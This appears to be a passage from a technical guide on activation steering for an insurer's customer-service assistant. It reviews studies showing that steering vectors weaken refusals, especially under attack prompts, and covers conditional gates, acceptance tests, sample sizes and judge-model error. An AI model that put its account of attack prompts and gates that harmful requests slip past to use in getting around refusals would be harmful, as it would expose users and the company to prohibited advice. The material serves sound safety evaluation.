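If newer models follow instructions more reliably, prompting will improve without extra work, and a vector that was worthwhile on last year's model may no longer be. Steering's collapse on exact wording seems more likely to persist, at least for simple vectors, because it appeared in all three model families that SteerEval tested and a single direction carries little information about which word to use. The insurer should compare a prompt and a vector again on each model it adopts.

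The tasks are a separate limitation that better models won't remove. These experiments used exam questions, rewriting exercises and general instructions, mostly in a single turn. The closest to customer service was the ten-turn conversation in which a language model played a person in distress.

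## Experiments on what steering does to safety

Most of the experiments so far measured whether steered answers stayed relevant, readable and correct. A company that makes its assistant warmer also needs to know whether the assistant will still refuse prohibited requests.

A steering vector can weaken refusals even when its purpose has nothing to do with safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested steering that a company might apply to make its own model more useful. They used only harmless examples to build two vectors, one to reduce needless refusals and one to make the model answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. The JSON vector raised the share of valid output from 61 to 74 percent on Llama 2 7B, from 63 to 69 percent on Llama 3 8B, and from 69 to 81 percent on Gemma 7B.

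The researchers then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests, both as written and with attack prompts, texts meant to get past a model's refusals. The simulated attackers could not see or change the vectors. On average, both vectors increased the share of harmful requests the models answered, and the increase was larger with attack prompts. In some cases, attacks on a steered model succeeded nearly 99 percent of the time.

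Predictably, a vector meant to reduce refusals also reduces refusals of harmful requests. The JSON result is more worrying for a company because few people reviewing a change of output format would think to check it for safety. All three models are at least two years old, though, and newer ones may refuse more firmly.

### How much harmful compliance changes

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of vectors on six models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They computed difference-of-averages vectors for traits not explicitly about refusal, such as openness, self-awareness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured harmful compliance, the share of 100 harmful requests that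 the model answered, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

The largest increase was 57 percentage points and the largest decrease was 50. Changes this large required attack prompts, and without them the change was typically under 15 points. The table shows the average absolute change across all traits and strengths. The researchers used two simple kinds of attack prompt, labeled A and B here.

| Model | No attack prompt | Attack prompt A | Attack prompt B |
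|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

A typical vector therefore did far less damage than the headline figure suggests, but some cases were much worse than the average. Steering Qwen 14B toward self-awareness raised harmful compliance from 4 to 42 percent without any attack prompt, and to 80 percent with one. Even an average change could matter to the insurer, whose unsteered assistant refuses 99 percent of prohibited requests. A loss of three points would take it below the required 98 percent.

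Before steering, the larger Qwen models complied with harmful requests less often than the 3B model, but steering changed their behavior more under attack. In the Auto Steer study, by contrast, the larger model lost less accuracy. A company can't assume that a bigger model will be safer to steer.

A trait's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Steering toward openness or sycophancy generally increased harmful compliance, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs reduced it. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also reduced harmful compliance, but it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. An engineer who tested only harmful requests would have recorded that vector as a safety improvement.

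### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction. They computed the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. If a steering vector points partly against this direction, adding it makes the model less likely to refuse.

The dot product measures the overlap. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers in two lists and add the results. Suppose that a model's activations have only two numbers, that its refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and that the insurer's courtesy vector is v = (2, −4). Then

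v · r = 2 × 0.6 + (−4) × 0.8 = −2

and adding v at α = 1 moves every activation two units against refusal.

Suppose also that this model refuses whenever h · r is above 2.5. An openly prohibited request with the activation (3, 4) scores 5. Steering changes the activation to (5, 0), which scores 3, so the model still refuses. A disguised request with the activation (4, 2) scores 4, so the unsteered model refuses it. But steering changes the activation to (6, −2), which scores 2, so the steered model answers. Real models don't have such a simple cutoff, but the example shows how a vector could pass a test made of open requests and fail one that includes disguised ones.

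Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both lists gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. In the example it is about −0.45. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with how fast harmful compliance rose as they increased the steering strength. The similarity accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the variation in that rate between vectors on the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, but 2 percent on the 3B model. These results come from the kind of attack prompt with the clearest effect, and the published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

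If overlap were the whole cause, removing it should solve the problem. An engineer can do this by subtracting the part of v that lies along r:

v − (v · r)r = (2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The dot product of the new vector with r is zero. When Li and colleagues did this with their vectors, the average change in harmful compliance shrank by only 15 to 25 percent on the five larger models, so most of the effect came from something else. They suggest two possible explanations: refusal depends on more than one direction, or later layers recreate the part they removed. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In its experiments on two small models, even five directions together didn't fully capture refusal in general contexts, which is a broader behavior than refusing harmful requests.

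Ong and colleagues found no sign that the cosine works as a safety check. Across about 50 vectors per model, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11 to −0.22) with its measured effect on the strictness of refusals. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation, which their data rule out. They used ordinary and borderline requests without attack prompts, so their result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' result, since the overlap may matter mainly under attack. In either case, a cosine near zero isn't enough to approve a vector.

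### Failures that appear only under changed conditions

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) examined whether steering changes only what it is meant to change. They call this specificity and divide it into three kinds. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that closely related behavior stays the same. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions still refuses harmful ones. Robust specificity means that this related behavior also stays the same when conditions change, such as when the model is given an attack prompt.

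They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce wrongful refusals and, separately, to make the model follow a supplied document that contradicts what the model learned in training. They used five methods for each purpose. The table shows the range of results across the five methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Purpose of steering | What the researchers measured | Unsteered | Change after steering |
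|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful refusals | Answers to legitimate requests that look harmful | 84% | 4 to 10 points better |
| Fewer wrongful refusals | Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | From 10 points worse to 1 better |
| Fewer wrongful refusals | Safe responses to harmful requests with attack prompts | 55% | 19 to 30 points worse |
| Following documents | Answers that match the supplied document | 35% | 17 to 22 points better |
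| Following documents | Correct answers with no document | 49% | From 6 points worse to 3 better |
| Following documents | Correct answers with an irrelevant document | 46% | 21 to 25 points worse |

A tester who stopped after the plain harmful requests would have approved most of these vectors, but every method caused a large loss with attack prompts. The paper reports this loss as 35 to 55 percent of the starting rate, which was 55 percent. The other three models lost between 5 and 18 points.

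As precautions, the researchers chose the steering strength that best separated legitimate from harmful requests and included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of good behavior. Leaving out the refusals made little difference to the results. Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations, where harmful requests with attack prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests will then do the same for harmful requests with attack prompts.

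These vectors were meant to change refusals, so they were more likely to affect safety than a vector for tone. The results for supplied documents are also useful because they involve no attacker. The insurer's assistant reads claim records and policy clauses, and the software will sometimes retrieve the wrong document. If a vector makes the assistant rely more on documents, the assistant could pass every test that supplies the right clause and still give a customer a wrong answer based on an irrelevant one.

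### Forecasting side effects to decide what to test

The insurer can't test every behavior under every condition, so it would be useful to forecast which behaviors a vector will disturb. Ong and colleagues tried to forecast 67 behaviors, including empathy, refusal strictness and the detection of harmful intent.

Similarity between vectors only weakly predicted how one behavior affected another. The best measure explained at most 23 percent of the variation. One reason is that side effects can be asymmetric, which similarity can't capture. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26 percent did so in opposite directions.

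Their own method uses only answers from the unsteered model:

1. Collect ordinary answers, record the activations, and have a judge model score each answer for every behavior.
2. For each behavior, find the direction r in a later layer that best predicts the judge's score.
3. Fit a table of numbers, W, that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where the vector will go.
4. For a new vector v, compute Wv, its expected effect on the later layer, and take the dot product with r. A positive result predicts more of the behavior, and a negative result predicts less.

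This took about 1,300 to 2,000 answers per model, less than 2 percent of the number needed to measure the effects directly. For the tenth of side effects that it predicted to be largest, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast is less useful for finding the behaviors that will change most. The same top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the large effects, and flagging half of all behaviors raised this to between 62 and 69 percent. Simply ranking behaviors by how easily other vectors had disturbed them was better at finding large effects, but it requires the resource-intensive measurements. Plain cosine similarity predicted direction nearly as well as the forecast in the cases it flagged, but it works only for behaviors that have their own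 working steering vector.

The judge model's scores may not be fully reliable. One researcher rated samples for 15 behaviors without seeing those scores, and the two rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's standard for only four behaviors, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent.

The insurer could still use such a forecast to add tests. Suppose it predicts that the courtesy vector will make replies longer and the assistant less alert to harmful intent. The insurer could then write more disguised requests and ask its raters to look for replies whose explanations make the decision hard to find. It could also compare several versions of the vector and start with the one with the least troubling forecast. But it shouldn't skip a safety test just because the forecast predicts no change. The method misses many large effects, and Ong and colleagues did not test it against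 attack prompts.

### Steering only when a condition is met

The main remedy that researchers propose is to leave most messages unsteered. Before the model answers, the software computes a score from the activations for the user's message and compares it with a threshold. The formula becomes

h' = h + gαv

where g is 1 if the score meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. When g is 0, the model behaves as if it had no steering vector.

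In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025) used conditional steering to make models refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. In addition to the refusal vector, they built a condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. A score measures how closely the direction of a message's activations matches the condition vector. A search over the training examples selects the layer, the threshold and whether to steer when the score is above or below it. On one model, the software added the refusal vector when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048.

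They tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Applying the refusal vector only when the condition was met increased refusals of harmful prompts and left refusals of harmless ones largely unchanged. Applying the same vector without the condition increased refusals of both.

*FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead computes the score using the few directions along which the activations for harmful requests vary most. It subtracts the average harmful activation from a new message's activation and calculates what share of the remainder's squared length lies along those directions. If the remainder is (3, 1) and the harmful activations vary only along the first coordinate, the score is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. For a remainder of (1, 3), it is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, FineSteer would steer only the first message.

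FineSteer also adjusts the vector to each message. Across seven kinds of attack, it raised the average share of attacks that failed from 49 to 98 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 99 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. The condition was essential for keeping the model useful. Without it, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to 34 percent, compared with 95 percent with the condition and 97 percent with no steering.

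AltSteer, whose gate compares a message with the refusal direction, is closer in purpose to the insurer's safety requirement because it makes the model decline a harmful request and then offer a safe alternative. According to *ALTSTEER*, the share of responses to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5 to 74.6 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, but the share of those alternatives that contained unsafe content rose from 8.6 to 18.0 percent. Multiplying these shares shows that responses with unsafe alternatives rose from about 2 to about 13 percent of all responses to harmful requests. The insurer's raters would therefore have to check the assistant's suggestions for prohibited advice.

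### What happens when the condition misfires

A gate can err by steering a message it should leave alone or by leaving alone one it should steer. The table shows how three conditional methods affected legitimate use of Llama 3.1 8B. The AltSteer and FineSteer results come from separate tests with different baselines, so each method is comparable only with the others in its own test. BiPO is an earlier method that steers every message.

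| Test and method | Legitimate requests that look harmful, answered | School mathematics, correct |
|---|---|---|
| AltSteer test: no steering | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| AltSteer test: conditional activation steering | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| AltSteer test: AltSteer | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| FineSteer test: no steering | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| FineSteer test: FineSteer | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| FineSteer test: BiPO | 8.4% | 16.0% |

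BiPO stopped 99 percent of attacks on this model, slightly more than FineSteer, but it did so by refusing almost everything. FineSteer and AltSteer had little effect on legitimate use.

Conditional activation steering failed almost completely on mathematics because its condition classified many of the problems as harmful. The developers of a competing method ran this test, so better tuning might have improved the result, although they chose the layer and threshold using the original method's procedure. Lee and colleagues probably got good results because their harmless test prompts, though new to the system, came from the same collection as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, while the mathematics problems came from elsewhere. The insurer would therefore need to test any gate on its own customers' messages, including ones full of dates, policy numbers and sums of money.

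Gates also miss harmful requests. On Llama, about 96 percent of the requests that activated AltSteer's gate were harmful, but the gate caught only 76.5 percent of all harmful requests. Its developers accepted this in return for fewer false alarms. Weng and colleagues say an attacker might be able to write harmful requests that stay below FineSteer's threshold, but they did not test this.

The insurer would use a gate in the opposite way, to turn its courtesy vector off when a message looks like a prohibited request. Lee and colleagues showed that reversing the threshold comparison makes the software steer exactly the messages it previously left alone, so the same method should work here, though no one appears to have tested it for tone.

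Suppose that the insurer's gate catches 76.5 percent of prohibited requests, as AltSteer's did. In the earlier example, the assistant refused 99 percent of them without steering and 96 percent at α = 4. With the gate, it would refuse

0.765 × 99% + 0.235 × 96% ≈ 98.3%

which just meets the requirement. But this assumes that the requests the gate misses are no harder to refuse than the others. They are more likely to be the well-disguised ones. If the steered assistant refused only 90 percent of those, the total would fall to about 96.9 percent and the insurer would fail its own test. The gate would also do nothing for the loss of accuracy at α = 4, since most claims questions would still receive the vector.

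### Repeating the safety tests after a change of tone

No published experiment measures how a courtesy vector affects prohibited requests in customer service. The closest evidence concerns vectors for output format, personality traits and fewer refusals, mostly on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In these experiments, neither a vector's purpose nor its similarity to the refusal direction reliably showed that it was safe. The insurer therefore has to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the assistant's tone, even if the prohibitions in the prompt have not changed. It also has to repeat them after changing the steering strength or a gate's threshold, because each change creates a new operating point.

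The repeated tests should include disguised requests as well as plain ones, because Goyal and Daumé found losses on disguised requests that plain ones did not reveal. They should also include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, because some vectors increase refusals of every kind. If the assistant reads documents, some of the test questions should come with an irrelevant document.

Sending the same messages to the old and new operating points helps, because the replies can then be compared message by message. Suppose the old one refused 396 of 400 prohibited requests and the new one refuses 390. The refusal rate has fallen from 99 to 97.5 percent, below the insurer's pass mark. The comparison might show that the new version refuses two requests that the old one answered and answers eight that the old one refused. The compliance lawyer can read those eight replies to see what kind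 of advice the warmer assistant has started to give.

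## Designing an acceptance test for a steered model

The insurer now has thresholds, a candidate steering strength and a list of behaviors that the vector might disturb. It uses these in an acceptance test to decide whether an operating point may go live. The test needs a pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results, and enough cases for a pass to be convincing.

### Three gates for a frozen setting

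Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, describe a benchmark that works much like such a test. They first chose a steering strength using questions set aside for calibration. For contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-averages method, they tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 and chose 1 for every model. When two strengths scored about equally, they preferred the one whose neighboring strengths also scored well. They then froze the vector, layer and strength, and applied three gates using new questions.

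| Gate | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Average probability the model assigns to the target answer | At least 0.70, and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model |
| Control | Share of questions on which the model chooses the target answer | At least 5 points above the unsteered model |
| Control | Variance of the improvement from question to question | At most 0.02 |
| Preserved ability | Average accuracy on four general tests of reading, knowledge and language | At most 2 points below the unsteered model |
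| Robustness | Target probability in the worst stress condition, divided by the normal steered value | At least 0.80 |

The study covers eight behaviors, including refusal and hallucination, and six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families. It compares contrastive activation addition with ITI and with two methods that use the main directions of variation in the activations. ITI trains a simple classifier to tell good examples from bad ones, then steers along the direction that separates them.

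The results for refusal on Llama 2 7B Chat, steered with contrastive activation addition, show how the gates work.

| Condition | Target probability | Share of the normal steered value |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.65 | – |
| Steering, normal questions | 0.77 | – |
| Vector built from a tenth of the examples | 0.80 | 104% |
| Prompt stating that a governance body is evaluating the model | 0.80 | 104% |
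| Options labeled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 0.79 | 103% |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.72 | 94% |
| Added rule to always side with humans | 0.63 | 82% |
| Questions encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 0.51 | 66% |

This operating point fails the control gate because its gain (0.12) is too small and its variance (0.05) is too large. It passes the ability gate, since average accuracy rose by 1.5 points. It keeps 92 percent of its effect on average but fails the robustness gate because of the Base64 result. An insurer has good reason to use the worst case as well, because good results in English don't help customers who write in Spanish.

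The same vector method looked stronger on hallucination. Steering raised the target probability from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered probability was only 0.67 under the evaluation prompt and 0.49 in Base64. However, the published results for this model give identical figures for hallucination and accepting correction, both without steering and under all four methods. One set may be a copying error, so the refusal figures are safer to rely on.

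For refusal, Ding and colleagues report results on all three gates for two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate. Contrastive activation addition passed the ability gate on every model, and ITI passed it on none. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma 7B passed the robustness gate.

That single pass shows a weakness in the gate. The target probability on Gemma started at 0.58 and fell to 0.48 in the worst conditions, about what guessing between two options would give. Because the gate measures the share of the effect that remains, a vector that has almost no effect to begin with can still pass. Any vector that starts at 0.625 or below can fall to 0.50 and pass.

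The stress results also omit the unsteered model. Every combination scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on refusal in Base64, so these small models may have been unable to read the questions. The insurer should run each stress condition with and without the vector to see which failures the vector causes. It should then require the steered assistant to meet the original standard in every condition, for example that at least 90 percent of replies are courteous and plain, rather than to keep a share of its earlier score.

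### Testing written replies

Every question in FaithSteer-BENCH is multiple choice, which makes scoring easy and exact. But because the model only picks an option, the benchmark can't detect rambling, repetition or a decision obscured by expressions of sympathy. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* noted in 2024 that many steering studies either didn't measure damage to performance or measured it in ways that underestimated it.

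The two formats can even produce opposite results. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built vectors to make two models correct a user's false statement instead of agreeing with it. They tested each of 64 facts twice, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. A good vector should improve the model's response to the first user without worsening its response to the second.

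When the researchers scored the models' preferences between ready-made answers, Qwen3 14B passed and DeepSeek V2 Lite failed, because the vector made DeepSeek do worse when the user was right. Three people then rated answers that the models wrote themselves. DeepSeek passed this test, stating the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, while Qwen failed, with a gain of under 2 points that could easily be chance. Passing one test therefore can't substitute for passing the other. The written answers were limited to 64 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show which format better predicts behavior in long conversations.

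Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models while the models either answered a questionnaire about risk-taking or performed a risky task. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, they report that the steering directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behavior. An insurer that asked its assistant which of two replies it would send might therefore learn little about the replies the assistant actually sends.

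Multiple-choice questions still suit the ability gate, where they can reveal a loss of knowledge with little effort. To test tone, helpfulness and refusals, the insurer needs complete replies to realistic messages.

### Why the vector's name isn't evidence

An engineer may call a vector "courtesy" because of the examples that produced it, but the acceptance test has to establish what the vector does.

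Luo and colleagues tested how much of a steering vector's effect depended on its particular direction. Their main experiment, on Qwen3 14B, compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy with 960 other vectors. They measured each vector's effect as the change in the model's preference for the truthful answer. They scaled every vector to shift the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, so that none could have a greater effect just by being larger.

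| Vector | Effect | Share of the original's effect |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 4.23 | 100% |
| The original, reversed | −3.90 | −92% |
| Random directions, average | 1.12 | 26% |
| Comparison vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original | 3.07 | 73% |

The direction mattered, because reversing it reversed the effect and none of the 320 random directions matched its effect. But random directions produced a quarter of the effect on average, and vectors that pointed mostly in other directions produced nearly three quarters. A good score on the target behavior therefore doesn't show that a vector isolates the concept it is named after. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model and could be quite different for courtesy.

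In three of four tests on paired facts, covering two models and two scoring methods, the vector against sycophancy raised the score when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right. The models may have learned to contradict people, which would have counted as honesty in a test with only mistaken users. A courtesy vector could cause the opposite failure, making the model agree with any upset policyholder. The insurer should therefore write its test messages in pairs from equally angry customers, one who is right about what the policy covers and one who is wrong.

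In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into features from a learned dictionary of the model's activations. The feature for the named concept appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4 percent of the time. This may partly be due to the dictionary, which is only an approximation, but the result gives no support for trusting the vectors' labels.

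Doubling the steering strength α may not give more of the same behavior. In Hewitt's November 2026 demonstration, one vector steered toward four tasks at four strengths.

Hewitt answers the objection that he trained his vectors to behave this way. He argues that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors often steer better with less damage to quality. His experiments don't show how often vectors behave this way when nobody designed them to, but testing at the exact strength that will be deployed is little trouble compared with learning of a problem from customers. If the insurer adds a second vector for plain language, it should test the two together, because their combined effect may not be the sum of their separate effects.

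An average can also hide cases that got worse, as *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found with seven kinds of prompt. The insurer should measure the overall gain and also count the replies that became less courteous.

### How many test cases are enough

Suppose that the assistant refuses every prohibited request in a test. This would be weak evidence after ten requests and stronger evidence after a thousand. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is

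(1 − p)ⁿ

To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the insurer needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.02, this is −2.996 / −0.0202 = 148.3, which rounds up to 149.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The insurer's requirement of 98 percent proper refusals corresponds to the first row. If the insurer sets separate limits for medical advice and exaggerated claims, it needs 149 cases of each. A limit of one failure in a thousand for medical advice would require about 3,000 cases.

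A test that allows no failures often rejects good assistants. An assistant that refuses 99 percent of prohibited requests has only a 22 percent chance of passing all 149 cases. With more cases, the insurer can allow some failures without becoming more likely to approve an assistant that fails 2 percent of the time.

| Test cases | Most failures allowed | Chance that an assistant with a 1% failure rate passes |
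|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% |
| 400 | 3 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

An assistant that refuses 396 of 400 requests scores 99 percent but narrowly fails this test, because four failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. The insurer has to decide in advance whether "at least 98 percent" refers to the test score or to the true refusal rate that the test demonstrates, which is a much stronger requirement.

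These calculations assume independent cases, and near-duplicates break that assumption. If an assistant refuses one request for advice about a sprained wrist, it will probably refuse the same request with the words in a different order. A common approximation for the number of independent cases that a test is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of versions of each request and r is the correlation between the results for versions of the same request. Suppose that the insurer writes 30 requests and has a language model reword each one until there are ten versions, for a total of 300. If r is 0.5, the test is worth 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent cases. With no failures, it rules out only failure rates above about 5.3 percent, even though 300 independent cases would rule out 1 percent. Running one prompt many times has the same drawback. Rewordings are still useful for finding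 weaknesses, but the insurer should record which cases belong together and count them accordingly.

Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If ten settings each had a true failure rate of exactly 2 percent, and the insurer tested each on its own 149 cases, at least one would have about a 40 percent chance of passing by luck. The calibration cases must therefore be separate from the final test cases. The insurer can compare as many settings as it likes on the calibration cases, then test only the chosen one on unused cases.

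Even a well-designed sample supports conclusions only about requests like those in it. A determined attacker keeps trying until something works, so a test failure rate below 1 percent doesn't mean that such an attacker will succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the insurer knows which replies failed. If a judge model decides, its errors change the score. Suppose that the judge passes 95 percent of good replies and fails 80 percent of bad ones, and that it passes 92 percent of the assistant's replies for tone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that dates from work on medical screening in 1978:

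true rate = (reported rate + s − 1) / (s + g − 1)

where g is the share of good replies that the judge passes and s is the share of bad replies that it fails. For the insurer,

true rate = (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.72 / 0.75 = 0.96

Of 1,000 replies, 960 are good, and the judge passes 95 percent of them, or 912. It also wrongly passes 20 percent of the 40 bad ones, or 8. The measured pass rate is therefore 920 out of 1,000, or 92 percent, although 96 percent of the replies are good.

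Here the judge's pass rate understated the assistant's quality. With a poor assistant, the pass rate would be too high. If only 60 percent of replies were good, for example, the judge would pass 65 percent. The judge's two kinds of error, failing good replies and passing bad ones, cancel out when exactly 80 percent of replies are good.

To find g and s, people must label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. This sample is small, so it adds its own uncertainty. If the insurer had the judge score 1,000 replies, and found g and s from 100 good and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 91 to 100 percent. The lower end is just above the tone requirement of 90 percent. Labeling 400 good replies instead of 100 would raise the lower end to about 92 percent, while scoring more replies with the judge would hardly change it.

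People could instead rate 200 randomly chosen replies without a judge model. If 192 passed, also 96 percent, the interval would be about 92 to 98 percent, which is narrower for the same number of human ratings. A judge model therefore adds little to a final test of this size. It is more useful earlier, when the insurer is comparing many settings and people can't read every reply.

A judge's error rates also depend on which model's replies it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this with two judges grading two models' answers to difficult exam questions. The table gives g + s − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

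| Subject | Judge | Judging Gemma 3 12B | Judging Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at spotting Gemma's mistakes in biology than at spotting Qwen's or at recognizing Gemma's correct answers. The correction divides by a measure of the judge's accuracy, so a low value magnifies every error in the estimate. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the judge error rates measured on one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

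Fiedler compared different models, not steered and unsteered versions of one model, but the insurer faces a similar risk because a courteous tone might make wrong answers more convincing to the judge. Suppose the judge passes 84 percent of the steered assistant's replies for correct resolution. With the error rates above, the true rate of correct resolution is 0.64 / 0.75, or about 85 percent, which meets the requirement. If the judge catches only half of the steered assistant's wrong answers instead of 80 percent, the true rate is 0.34 / 0.45, or about 76 percent, which is well below the requirement. The insurer should therefore measure the judge's errors on replies from the operating point it is testing.

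### How reliable judge models are for tone and safety

Published agreement between judge models and people on tone ranges from good to almost none. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judge models and people agreed 88 percent of the time (kappa 0.75) on whether a reply's tone and style suited the user, while people agreed with one another 98 percent of the time (kappa 0.94). On other qualities in the same study, the kappa between judge models and people fell as low as 0.03.

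Results also differ between judges. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared three models with experts who rated the empathy in conversations. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Depending on the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.45 or 0.55, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 0.29 or 0.35. Newer models have since replaced all three.

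Narrower traits can be even harder to judge. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared judges' and people's average scores for 300 replies. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, the trait closer to courtesy. Agreement improved when the researchers averaged the scores for each model. A judge may therefore rank operating points reasonably well but still be poor at identifying which individual replies were rude.

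Low agreement between a judge and human raters can result from disagreement among the raters themselves. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports correlations between a judge and people of 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms, and argues that agreement among people sets a practical ceiling. That ceiling can be very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 replies with an average correlation of 0.97, so inconsistency among them would hardly explain a judge's disagreement with their ratings. The insurer needs to measure agreement among its own raters before it can interpret the judge's agreement with them.

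The evidence closest to the insurer's situation is discouraging. Luo and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B judge replies from steered and unsteered models. They decided beforehand that it had to score at least 0.80 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.56. The three human raters had all agreed on nearly every reply, so the task was unambiguous. The researchers kept the judge's verdicts out of their main conclusions.

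*What Users Cannot See* (2026) provides some indirect support for using judges to assess safety. It compared two judges with clinically trained experts on replies to people seeking emotional support, and found agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 (kappa) on how far a reply soothed, reframed or endorsed. The judge in Ong and colleagues' study of side effects also agreed well enough with a human rater on detecting harmful intent. Neither result shows that a judge would recognize prohibited medical advice inside a sympathetic message about a claim.

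Small errors by the judge also matter more for safety because the limits are tighter. A judge that wrongly fails 5 percent of good replies would give a perfect assistant a score of 95 percent, below the required 98. Having people check every reply that the judge fails corrects these errors, but it doesn't catch bad replies that the judge passes. If the judge catches only 80 percent of bad replies, the insurer needs 186 cases without a failure, instead of 149, to rule out a 2 percent failure rate. People can read several hundred refusals in a few days, so the insurer should have them read every one for the final safety test.

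### What the test record should contain

Someone who didn't run the test should be able to repeat it and check the decision. Luo and colleagues' experiment is a useful example, although it is more elaborate than most companies need. They fixed their pass marks before seeing the results. For each vector, they stored a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They also kept the seeds (starting numbers) for their random vectors, which later let them rebuild all 960 exactly.

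The insurer's record could contain the following.

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Operating point | Model version, full prompt, vector file, layer, strength, which tokens the software steers, decoding settings and software versions, with a hash of each file |
| Origin of the vector | The examples and code that produced it |
| Requirements | The scenarios, pass marks and permitted failures, with the date and the name of the person who approved them |
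| Test cases | Every message, where it came from, which cases are near-duplicates, and which ones the insurer used for calibration |
| Results | Every complete reply, with and without steering |
| Ratings | The rubric, each person's separate ratings, the judge's version and instructions, and its measured error rates |
| Calculations | The code for the scores, corrections and confidence intervals |
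| History | Failed and abandoned runs, corrections, exceptions and the final decision |

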